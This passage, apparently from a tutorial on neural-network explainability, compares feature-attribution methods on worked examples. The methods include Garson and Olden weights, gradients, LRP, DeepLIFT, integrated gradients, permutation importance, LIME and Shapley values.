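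Cheng and colleagues first tested REALM on an artificial surface made of five flat pieces. When set to find five groups, it followed the true boundaries more closely than two earlier methods. They then tested it on three real tabular datasets, using AUC (higher is better) for forest cover and root mean squared error for the other two.

| Dataset | Groups | Single linear model | REALM | Original network |
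|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 50 | 203 | 142 | 89 |
| California house prices (error) | 150 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Forest cover type (AUC) | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

REALM beat the other interpretable models on all three datasets, but some of those models were weak baselines. The hourly rental counts have a standard deviation of about 181, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 181. The single linear model did worse than that, and so did the additive model, whose error was 241. Both probably had a setup problem.

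The results also do not measure fidelity to the network. The linear models are fitted mainly to the true labels, and the original network labels only the artificial records added to small groups. On the bicycle data, the root-mean-square errors of REALM and the network differ by 53 rentals, so their predictions must differ by at least that much in root mean square. REALM is therefore better described as a new model that uses the network's regions than as an explanation of the network's predictions. Fitting the linear models to the network's outputs instead would make REALM a surrogate in the strict sense.

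Having many groups makes the explanation harder to read. For California house prices, there are 150 formulas to read, and the formula for the largest group uses all eight inputs. Adding groups does not always improve accuracy. On the bicycle data, the error was 135 with 10 groups and 142 with 50.

The explanation of the groups can also be unreliable. The logistic regression identified them almost perfectly for forest cover but much less well for California, with an AUC of 0.74. Cheng and colleagues tested a variant in which the logistic regression assigns records to groups and the linear models are refitted to those groups. This variant performed at most 1.6% worse on any of their six datasets, three of which were image datasets, and slightly better on the bicycle and California data. It is the better choice for explanation because the logistic regression that explains a record's group also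 determines it.

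## Scoring inputs from the network's weights and gradients

The oldest feature relevance methods score each input using the network's weights, which gives one set of scores for the whole network. Later methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input, so the scores can differ between predictions.

### Garson's and Olden's formulas

Garson's algorithm and Olden's connection weight approach both follow each input through the hidden units to the output. For H hidden units with input weights w_ji and output weights v_j, the scores are

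Garson_i = (1/H) · Σⱼ ( |w_ji·v_j| / Σₖ |w_jk·v_j| )

Olden_i = Σⱼ w_ji·v_j

*Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) gives both formulas without the factor 1/H, which is needed to make Garson's scores add up to 1.

In the running example, |x1 − x2|, each input supplies half of the absolute weight at each hidden unit, so Garson's formula gives 50% and 50%. Olden's formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 for x1 and −1 + 1 = 0 for x2, which would suggest that neither input matters.

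Olden's score is the slope of a ReLU network where all its hidden units are on. The two units of the running example are never on together, so the score does not apply at any point in the square. The three-unit network from the first section, g(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), has the same outputs as the running example for all non-negative inputs, but Olden's formula gives it scores of 1 and −1. These are the correct slopes where x1 is larger, but their signs are wrong where x2 is larger. Swapping x1 and x2 in the formula for g leaves these outputs unchanged but changes the scores to −1 and 1.

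Garson's formula again gives g's two inputs 50% each. Replacing the unit that calculates ReLU(x1) with two identical units, each with an output weight of −1/2, changes the scores to 62.5% and 37.5%, although the network's outputs stay the same.

The output weight v_j also cancels out of Garson's fraction because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A hidden unit with an output weight of 0.001 therefore counts as much as one with a weight of 1,000. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* lists the missing output weights and the loss of signs as the algorithm's two obvious drawbacks. In that study's model of dye removal by enzymes, a modified version of the algorithm that includes the output weights ranked the inputs in the same order as Olden's formula.

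According to the documentation for NeuralNetTools on CRAN, the R package archive, Garson's algorithm works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Olden's formula also works with several hidden layers, but the documentation warns against comparing its scores between models.

### Simulations with opposite results

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested several methods on simulated data in which the importance of each input was known. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for Olden's formula and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's algorithm did worst. *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (Fischer, 2015) criticised the design of most earlier comparisons and reported a new simulation, in which Garson's algorithm was preferable to Olden's formula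 in every sample.

The shape of the simulated relations could explain the conflict. The 2004 abstract describes them only as defined numeric relationships, so they may or may not have been linear. If they were, the test favoured Olden's formula, because its scores are the exact coefficients of a network with linear hidden units. Fischer was interested in nonlinear functions, where an input can raise the output in one region and lower it in another. The terms in Olden's sum can then cancel out, as they do in the running example.

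Mendez and colleagues compared Olden's scores with the coefficients of partial least squares, a linear method, on metabolomics data (concentrations of small molecules in biological samples). The two methods identified similar sets of molecules. This supports Olden's formula for roughly linear relations, but a linear method cannot confirm the score of an input that acts through interactions.

They also retrained the network on many random resamples of the data and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score. This is a sensible precaution for any score that depends on the weights, because two training runs can produce nearly the same outputs with different weights.

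### Gradient and gradient times input

The gradient depends only on the function, not on how the weights produce it. At (0.9, 0.2), |x1 − x2| has a slope of 1 with respect to x1 and −1 with respect to x2, and the three-unit network g has the same slopes.

Kärkkäinen (2015) gives each input of a multilayer network a single score by averaging the absolute values of these slopes over the training data. In the running example, both inputs score 1. Without the absolute values, the opposite slopes on the two sides of the diagonal would average to 0.

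A slope shows how sensitive the output is to an input, but not how much of the output is due to the input's current value. A simple way to account for that value is to multiply the slope by it, which *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes as a baseline approach to visualising relevance. At (0.9, 0.2), gradient times input gives scores of 0.9 and −0.2, which add up to the output of 0.7. The scores always add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases.

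If a network has biases, its gradient-times-input scores may not add up to its output. Suppose a fee is ReLU(x − 10), so it applies only when x exceeds 10. At x = 11 the fee is 1, but gradient times input is 11. The score is 0 just below x = 10 and about 10 just above it, although the fee hardly changes.

The scores also depend on where each input's zero is set. In the running example, only the difference between the two inputs matters, so subtracting 0.5 from both leaves every output unchanged. But the scores at the same point change from 0.9 and −0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3. An analyst who standardises the inputs before training will therefore get different scores from one who does not, even if their networks make identical predictions.

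### Saturation

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. But x does affect the output, which would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation, in which an input has already had its full effect and a small change makes no difference.

Classifiers often saturate because a logistic output flattens near 0 and 1. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is 4% of its value at 0.5. An analyst can avoid this part of the problem by explaining the score that the network converts into a probability, but hidden units can also saturate.

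### Relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, was designed to divide up the output itself instead of measuring its slope. It starts with the output value as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. In the basic rule, unit i in one layer receives

R_i = Σⱼ ( a_i·w_ji / z_j ) · R_j

from the units j in the next layer, where a_i is the activity of unit i and z_j is the weighted sum that unit j receives, including its bias. Each unit therefore passes relevance back in proportion to what it received from each source. Practical versions add a small number to z_j, because the fractions become very large when z_j is near zero.

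At (0.9, 0.2) the whole output of 0.7 comes from h1. Its weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so x1 receives 0.9/0.7 of the relevance and x2 receives −0.2/0.7 of it, or 0.9 and −0.2. These scores equal gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two methods always give the same scores if all activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. So in the saturation example the basic rule gives x a score of 0, and all the relevance goes to the output's bias.

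Deep Taylor decomposition, by Montavon and colleagues, was an attempt to derive the propagation rules from a mathematical principle. It treats the relevance of each unit as a function of the units below, looks for a nearby point where that relevance is zero, and uses the slopes there to divide it up. For ReLU units with non-negative inputs, this leads to a rule that uses only the positive weights:

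R_i = Σⱼ ( a_i·w⁺_ji / Σₖ a_k·w⁺_jk ) · R_j

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. h1 has a positive weight only for x1, so at (0.9, 0.2) x1 receives 0.7 and x2 receives 0. The corresponding zero point is (0.2, 0.2), which the method reaches by lowering x1 until the output is zero. Scores from this rule are never negative when the output is positive, so they cannot show that an input lowered the output.

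### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the output and the output for a reference input, which plays the role of a baseline. *ISeeU* (2019), which applies the method to predictions of death in intensive care, suggests using expert knowledge or the average of each input to choose the reference. The standard version, called the Rescale rule, has four steps:

1. Run the network on the reference and on the actual input, and record the values of all units.
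2. For each hidden unit, divide the change in its output by the change in its weighted sum. The result is the unit's multiplier.
3. Along each path from an input to the output, multiply all the weights and multipliers together, then add up the paths.
4. Multiply the total by the change in the input.

In the saturation example, with a reference of x = 0, the hidden unit's weighted sum falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. Multiplying this by the two weights on the path, both −1, gives 1/2 for the whole path. Since x rose by 2, x gets a score of 1, which equals the change in the network's output.

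*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives a second reason for comparing with a reference: it avoids assigning misleading importance to biases. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, a reference of 0 gives a multiplier of 1/11 and a score of 1 instead of 11.

The same paper adds a rule called RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. At each unit, it averages the effect of adding the positive part before and after the negative part. At the input (0.9, 0.2), with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives x1 and x2 scores of 0.9 and −0.2, while RevealCancel gives 0.7 and 0. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether x2 seems to lower the output or have no effect.

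### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), combines the gradient's independence from the weights with DeepLIFT's ability to deal with saturation. Instead of using the slope at one point, it averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. For the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1.

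In a network with one hidden layer, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give identical scores. A unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so the unit's average slope is the change in its output divided by the change in its weighted sum, which is the Rescale rule's multiplier. With more layers, the two methods' scores can differ. According to Sarpong and Commey, the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients as the difference between the input and the reference shrinks.

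The choice of baseline can change both the size and the sign of a score. The line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.2) stays on the side of the diagonal where the slopes are 1 and −1, so input changes of 0.9 and 0.2 give scores of 0.9 and −0.2. From (0.5, 0.5), the slopes are the same but the changes are 0.4 and −0.3, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.3. The score of x2 changes sign because raising x2 from 0 to 0.2 narrows the gap between the inputs, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 widens the gap.

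| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole square | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that most networks have a baseline with an output near zero. In the running example, every point on the diagonal is such a baseline, and either input can receive the whole output depending on which point is chosen. With the baseline (0.2, 0.9), both inputs change by 0.7 but score 0, because the slopes before and after the diagonal cancel.

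The variant in the last row, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines. The scores then depend on the distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline, and they add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines.

### Testing the methods on three axioms

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable score should have. Three of them separate the methods in this section:

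- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one value only and have different outputs, that value must have a score other than zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output and the output at the baseline.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input changes, it has to account for the whole difference in the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that completeness lets each score be interpreted as a share of that difference.

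*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists DeepLIFT and LRP as methods that violate implementation invariance. A small pair of networks can demonstrate this for DeepLIFT:

p(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

q(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2))

For all inputs between 0 and 1, p and q have the same output, which is 0.2 at (0.9, 0.2). With a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives scores of 0.26 and −0.06 for p but 0.4 and −0.2 for q. Integrated gradients gives 0.26 and −0.06 for both.

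Whether LRP is invariant depends on the rule. The basic rule agrees with gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it is invariant there as long as biases keep their share of the relevance. If the rule spreads that share over the inputs, p and q get the same conflicting scores as with DeepLIFT. The positive-weight rule from deep Taylor decomposition is not invariant either. At (0.9, 0.2), it gives the inputs scores of 0.7 and 0 for the running example but 0.61 and 0.09 for the three-unit network g.

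Here is how the methods do on all three axioms for ReLU networks. Garson's and Olden's formulas have no baseline, so for them sensitivity means that any input that can change the output must have a nonzero score.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson | Yes | No | No |
| Olden | No | No | No |
| Gradient | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Only without biases |
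| LRP, basic rule | No | Only if biases keep their share | Only without biases |
| Deep Taylor, positive-weight rule | No | No | Only without biases |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other methods besides integrated gradients satisfy all three. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) presents a theorem that every method satisfying completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms averages slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, or combines the averages from several paths. The first further axiom, linearity, requires the scores for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the models' scores. The second requires a score of zero for any input that the model does not depend on.

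The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but a combination of paths can do so too. For the baseline (0, 0) and input (0.9, 0.2) used earlier, changing x1 first and then x2 gives scores of 0.9 and −0.2, while changing x2 first gives 0.5 and 0.2. Averaging the scores for each input gives 0.7 and 0, which are the Shapley values from game theory. The axioms therefore allow two well-founded methods that give different answers about whether x2 lowered the output.

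### Failures on linear networks

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues argued that three popular methods, LRP, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, fail even on a linear network, where explanation should be easiest. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are variants of the gradient that discard negative values during the backward pass through the ReLU units.

Suppose x1 is the quantity of interest y plus some noise, and x2 is the same noise alone. A linear network can recover y exactly as x1 − x2. Its gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, although x2 contains no information about y. Kindermans and colleagues wanted an explanation to score only the inputs that contain signal, which here means x1. Their method, PatternNet, replaces each weight with an estimate of how the input varies with the output, which gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

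The gradient's score of −1 for x2 is correct about the network, because raising x2 alone lowers the output. It also reflects x2's usefulness, since the network could not remove the noise without it. But the score misleads a reader who takes it to mean that high values of x2 go with low values of y. Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms but can be misread in the same way, since with a baseline of (0, 0) its scores are x1 and −x2.

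### Shattered gradients

In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between inputs that are almost identical. The ten-layer function from the section on linear regions is an extreme case. Its 1,024 pieces have slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024, so moving the input by a thousandth can reverse the sign of the input's score, even though the output stays between 0 and 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues analysed this behaviour in 2017 and called it the shattered gradients problem. The gradient of a ReLU network at a given point is a sum over the paths from an input to the output whose units are all on. If each point switches on half of the units in a layer, independently of other points, only half of the units that are on for one point are also on for another. Each extra layer therefore halves the correlation between the gradients at two points, which is about 0.25 after two layers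 and 0.001 after ten. In very deep networks, the gradients look like white noise. Connections that skip layers make the correlation fall much more slowly.

The analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, so it does not show how irregular a trained network is. But it suggests that the problem is smaller for the networks with one or two hidden layers that practitioners often use on tabular data.

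Averaging can make the scores more stable. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. This average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the function, whose output at each point is the original function's average output under the same noise. In the running example, the slope of x1 at (0.55, 0.5) is 1, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input gives an average slope of 0.28. Both slopes are correct, but the average is lower because some noisy inputs fall on the other side of the diagonal, where the slope is opposite. Too much noise also removes real structure. For the function with 1,024 pieces, noise much wider than a piece gives an average slope near 0.

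Integrated gradients also averages gradients, but along a line from the baseline to the input instead of around the input. Shattered gradients make this average harder to estimate, because 20 points on the line can miss most of the changes in slope. For the same function, an estimated score can be off by hundreds when the true score lies between 0 and 1. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so if they do not, the analyst needs more points.

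### Integrated Hessians and scores for pairs

Any method that gives one score per input must divide the effect of an interaction among the inputs involved. For the product x1·x2 at (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 3 of the output of 6. The sum x1 + x2 at (3, 3) gets the same scores, so a reader cannot tell from the scores which function has an interaction.

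Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. The score of x1 is itself a function of all the inputs, so an analyst can ask how much each input contributes to that score. The result is a table with one entry for each pair, including each input paired with itself. For two different inputs i and j, the entry is

score_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + s·t·(x − x′)) ds dt

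Each row of the table adds up to that input's ordinary score. For the sum x1 + x2, the entries that pair different inputs are 0. For the product x1x2 at (2, 3), all four entries are 1.5, so the table shows the interaction, but half of the output of 6 is still in the entries that pair an input with itself. These entries are not main effects in the sense of functional ANOVA, which with the same baseline would assign all 6 to the interaction.

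ReLU networks cause a further problem because they have no curvature inside a linear region. In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.2) stays in one region, so Integrated Hessians gives an interaction of 0. Functional ANOVA with the same baseline gives −0.4 because it also uses the outputs at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.2), which lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. A common remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training, but then the result depends on the amount of smoothing.

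Butler and colleagues generalise the method to groups of three or more inputs by applying integrated gradients once for each member of the group. They tested it on 500 points from the formula 3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8 plus noise, and the scores recovered the correct pairs and triples. However, the model was a Gaussian process, which is smooth, so the test provides little evidence about ReLU networks.

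### Causal integrated gradients

When inputs depend on each other, the straight line from the baseline to the input can pass through combinations of values that never occur. Earlier modifications of the path tried to reduce noise, for instance by avoiding regions with steep slopes. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, instead use knowledge of which inputs cause which others. For each input with known causes, they fit a model that predicts the input from those causes. They then credit the causes with the part of the input's contribution that they account for, and credit the input with the rest.

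Suppose that x1 causes x2 in the running example, and that the expected value of x2 is 0.5·x1. At (0.9, 0.2), with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are as follows:

- The direct effect of x1 is 0.9, as in ordinary integrated gradients.
- Raising x1 to 0.9 would normally raise x2 by 0.45, which lowers the output by 0.45. This indirect effect leaves x1 with a total of 0.45.
- The actual x2 is 0.2, or 0.25 less than expected. This shortfall widens the gap between the inputs, so x2 gets a score of 0.25.

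The scores still add up to 0.7, but x2's score has changed from −0.2 to 0.25. An input that the network does not use can also get a score if it causes an input that the network does use. This is deliberate, because the method is meant to find the original causes, but it makes the scores unsuitable for checking whether a network uses a forbidden input, such as an applicant's sex.

On synthetic data with known causal effects, the method ranked the inputs by effect about as accurately as causal Shapley values did, and took minutes instead of hours. This test used a linear model, and the method was given the true causal relations between the inputs. With a wrong causal graph, the scores would still add up correctly, so checking completeness would not reveal the mistake. On simulated gene data, the method was the most accurate at finding the genes that drive the activity of others.

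## Scoring inputs by changing or removing them

An analyst can also score inputs without access to the network's weights or gradients, by changing or removing an input and comparing the outputs. The most common methods are permutation importance, LIME and Shapley values. They differ mainly in what replaces the original value and in how many inputs change at once.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a network's error grows when the values of one input no longer belong to the right records. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, and it works for any model:

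1. Run the network on a set of records and calculate its average error, for instance the squared error.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among the records, leaving the other inputs in place.
3. Run the network again and subtract the original error from the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several shuffles, average the results, and move on to the next input.

In the running example, |x1 − x2|, suppose that both inputs are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that the true values equal the network's outputs. Shuffling either input then raises the squared error from 0 to 0.1. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for independent inputs, squared error and a perfect model, an input's permutation importance is twice its total Sobol index times the output's variance. Here the variance is 1/18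 and each input's total index is 0.9, which gives 2 × 0.9 × 1/18 = 0.1.

To explain the network itself, an analyst can always meet the "perfect model" condition by using the network's own outputs as the labels. If the analyst uses the true labels instead, the score measures how much the network's accuracy depends on the input. This score can be negative if the network uses the input badly.

Permutation importance follows the total index, so it detects inputs that act only through interactions, but it does not show that an interaction is responsible. The function 0.775·x1 + 0.775·x2 has no interaction, yet both its inputs also score 0.1. Shuffling both inputs at once distinguishes this function from the running example. The error rises to 0.2 for the sum, equal to the two separate increases added together, but only to 0.11 for the running example, because the separate scores count the interaction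 twice.

### LIME

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model around it. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the procedure:

1. Create altered copies of the case and run the network on them. For text, a copy leaves out some of the words. For tabular data, it has different values.
2. Give each copy z the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the case x and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
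3. Select a limited number of inputs with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
4. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs by weighted least squares. Its slopes are the scores.

At (0.5, 0.5) in the running example, this gives slopes of zero at every width. Each copy (0.5 + a, 0.5 + b) has the same output as its mirror image (0.5 − a, 0.5 − b), so in a symmetric neighbourhood any upward trend on one side cancels out on the other. A network that always returns the same number would also get slopes of zero, but the running example's output changes as fast here as anywhere else.

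Away from the diagonal, the slopes depend on the width. The table gives the slope of x1 for many copies spread evenly in all directions. The slope of x2 has the same size and the opposite sign.

| Width σ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

Each of these slopes correctly describes the best linear fit for its own neighbourhood, but a reader who sees only the slope of 0.08 at (0.55, 0.5) might conclude that x1 hardly matters there.

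A very small width leaves few copies to learn from. With σ = 0.01, a copy at a distance of 0.02 has a weight of 0.02, and of 5,000 copies drawn evenly from the square, about six are that close or closer. The slopes then depend on which six points were drawn, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction. With σ = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.02 at a distance of 0.2, and about 630 copies lie within that distance. With 10 inputs instead of two, there would usually be none. Drawing the copies close to the case avoids this waste, but the analyst still has to choose how close.

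*Why Should I Trust You?* describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies have low weights. But low weights also reduce the number of copies that influence the fit, which increases random variation. The paper also notes that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, and suggests showing users how well the linear model fits. At (0.5, 0.5), the linear model's R² is 0 even though the outputs vary, which would at least warn users not to trust the zero slopes. Repeating the procedure with several widths and random seeds is a useful second check.

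### Shapley values

LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction. Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed for dividing a team's winnings among its members, always add up. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the inputs in the set S keep their actual values and something else, such as a baseline, replaces the rest. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

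where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. This is the average change in the output from adding input i, over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

At (0.9, 0.2), with a baseline of (0, 0), this average gives the scores from the previous section, 0.7 for x1 and 0 for x2. Integrated gradients gives 0.9 and −0.2 because its straight path stays on one side of the diagonal.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the popular SHAP framework and based the case for Shapley values on three properties:

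- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that adding an input makes at least as large a difference as before, whichever other inputs are present, the input's score does not fall.

Among explanations that are a sum with one term per input, only Shapley values have all three properties. Such a sum is poorly suited to a network with strong interactions between inputs.

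Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's judgement. In one story, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. Participants divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms, and their answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values, which are 1 and 1, than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But because the task required them to divide the score, they could not give the more informative answer that each symptom adds 5 on its own and having both takes away 8. Agreement with people's sense of fair shares also doesn't show that the scores describe the network correctly.

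### Exact calculation, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP

Calculating the scores exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs, so each extra input doubles the number of subsets. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable for a small multilayer network. Twenty have about a million, and averaging over 100 replacement records for each subset takes about 105 million runs of the network. Linear models don't require going through every subset. If the inputs are independent, each input's score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

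KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets. It resembles LIME, with inputs that are either present or absent, but it replaces the distance weights with

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With 10 inputs, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to match the network exactly there. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression on all sets with these weights returns the exact Shapley values.

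The regression has no interaction terms, so with a limited sample, strong interactions act as noise. A common remedy is paired sampling, which samples each set together with its complement (the inputs left out of the set). Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that with paired sampling, KernelSHAP returns exactly the same scores as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of inputs. A short calculation suggests why. Let z₁ and z₂ each be 1 if the corresponding input is present and 0 if it is absent. The pair's term is z₁z₂ for a set and (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) for its complement. The difference between them is z₁ + z₂ − 1, which contains no interaction.

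Interactions among three or more inputs still cause errors. Adding terms for triples made the estimates more accurate in *PolySHAP*'s tests on datasets with up to 30 inputs, but helped less with 60 or more, because there were too many triples to include. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) similarly reports that adding interaction terms reduces the error at first, then increases it as the regression starts to overfit.

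DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's structure. It calculates Shapley values for each small component, such as a weighted sum or an activation function, and passes them back through the layers as DeepLIFT does. The result equals the Shapley values of the whole network only under simplifying assumptions, including that the network is linear. At (0.9, 0.2) in the running example, with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepSHAP gives 0.9 and −0.2, the same scores as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. The exact Shapley values are 0.7 and 0. Both pairs add up to 0.7, so checking the total would not reveal the error. For a small network with few inputs, exact calculation is better.

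### Shapley interaction values

At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs of the running example have a Shapley value of 0. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0, so each input's average change is 0. An input that the network ignored would also score 0. Oh criticises SHAP and LIME for absorbing interactions into the scores of single inputs, and this example is an extreme case.

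A score for the pair avoids the problem. For inputs i and j, the Shapley interaction value is

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

with the sum over all sets S that contain neither input. At (1, 1) this is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. At (0.9, 0.2) it is 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.4, which matches the functional ANOVA interaction for the same baseline, whereas Integrated Hessians gave 0.

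Adding these values to the ordinary Shapley values gives the wrong total. At (0.9, 0.2) the sum is 0.7 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.3, but the output is 0.7. A family of scores called n-Shapley values corrects this by removing each input's share of the interaction from that input's score. This leaves 0.9 for x1, 0.2 for x2 and −0.4 for the pair. At (1, 1) the corrected scores are 1, 1 and −2. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), the scores form an exact additive breakdown of the output when they include interactions of every size.

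A network with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, and estimating each one separately would take too long. ProxySHAP, by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, estimates them together:

1. Sample sets of inputs and run the model on each set, with replacements for the absent inputs.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict the model's output from which inputs are present.
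3. Calculate the interaction values of the trees exactly. Two inputs can interact in a tree only if they occur on the same path, so most pairs drop out at once.
4. If the sample is large enough, estimate the interactions in what the trees failed to predict and add them as a correction.

The correction makes the method converge to the exact values, but it can add more error than it removes. For interactions among k of n inputs, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled sets. With 100 inputs, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of samples is much larger than n^(k−1).

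Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best methods for small samples (ProxySPEX) and large ones (KernelSHAP-IQ). It also handled more than 1,000 inputs. Thies and colleagues note that the explained model in many of the tabular tests was a set of boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method like ProxySHAP. They report that the advantage persisted for other models, such as transformers and graph neural networks, but they name no plain multilayer network among the models tested.

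In the running example, the outputs for the four sets at (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the XOR pattern that greedy trees fail to learn. If the network also had many irrelevant inputs, the trees might miss its strongest interaction, and the correction would have to recover it. An analyst who suspects that two inputs interact this way can calculate their interaction value separately before using the method.

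### Correlated inputs

In the earlier case where x1 equals x2 in every record, the running example always outputs 0. Yet shuffling x1 raises the squared error from 0 to 1/6. The whole increase comes from points where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the records.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data do not determine what a network does in such cases, so the score partly measures arbitrary behaviour.

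They tested the effect on a linear relation with 10 inputs and 2,000 records. The first five inputs had the same true coefficient, and the first two had a correlation of about 0.9. Linear models correctly ranked all five equally. Networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, like random forests, ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input with a larger coefficient. But when Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained in different software, only the random forests inflated the correlated inputs' scores. The networks scored them about the same as independent inputs. Correlation can therefore distort the scores, but whether it does depends on how the particular network behaves outside the data.

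One remedy is to shuffle only the part of an input that the others do not predict. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and reverse the conversion. If the dependence between the inputs has a standard form called a Gaussian copula, the new points follow the same distribution as the real ones.

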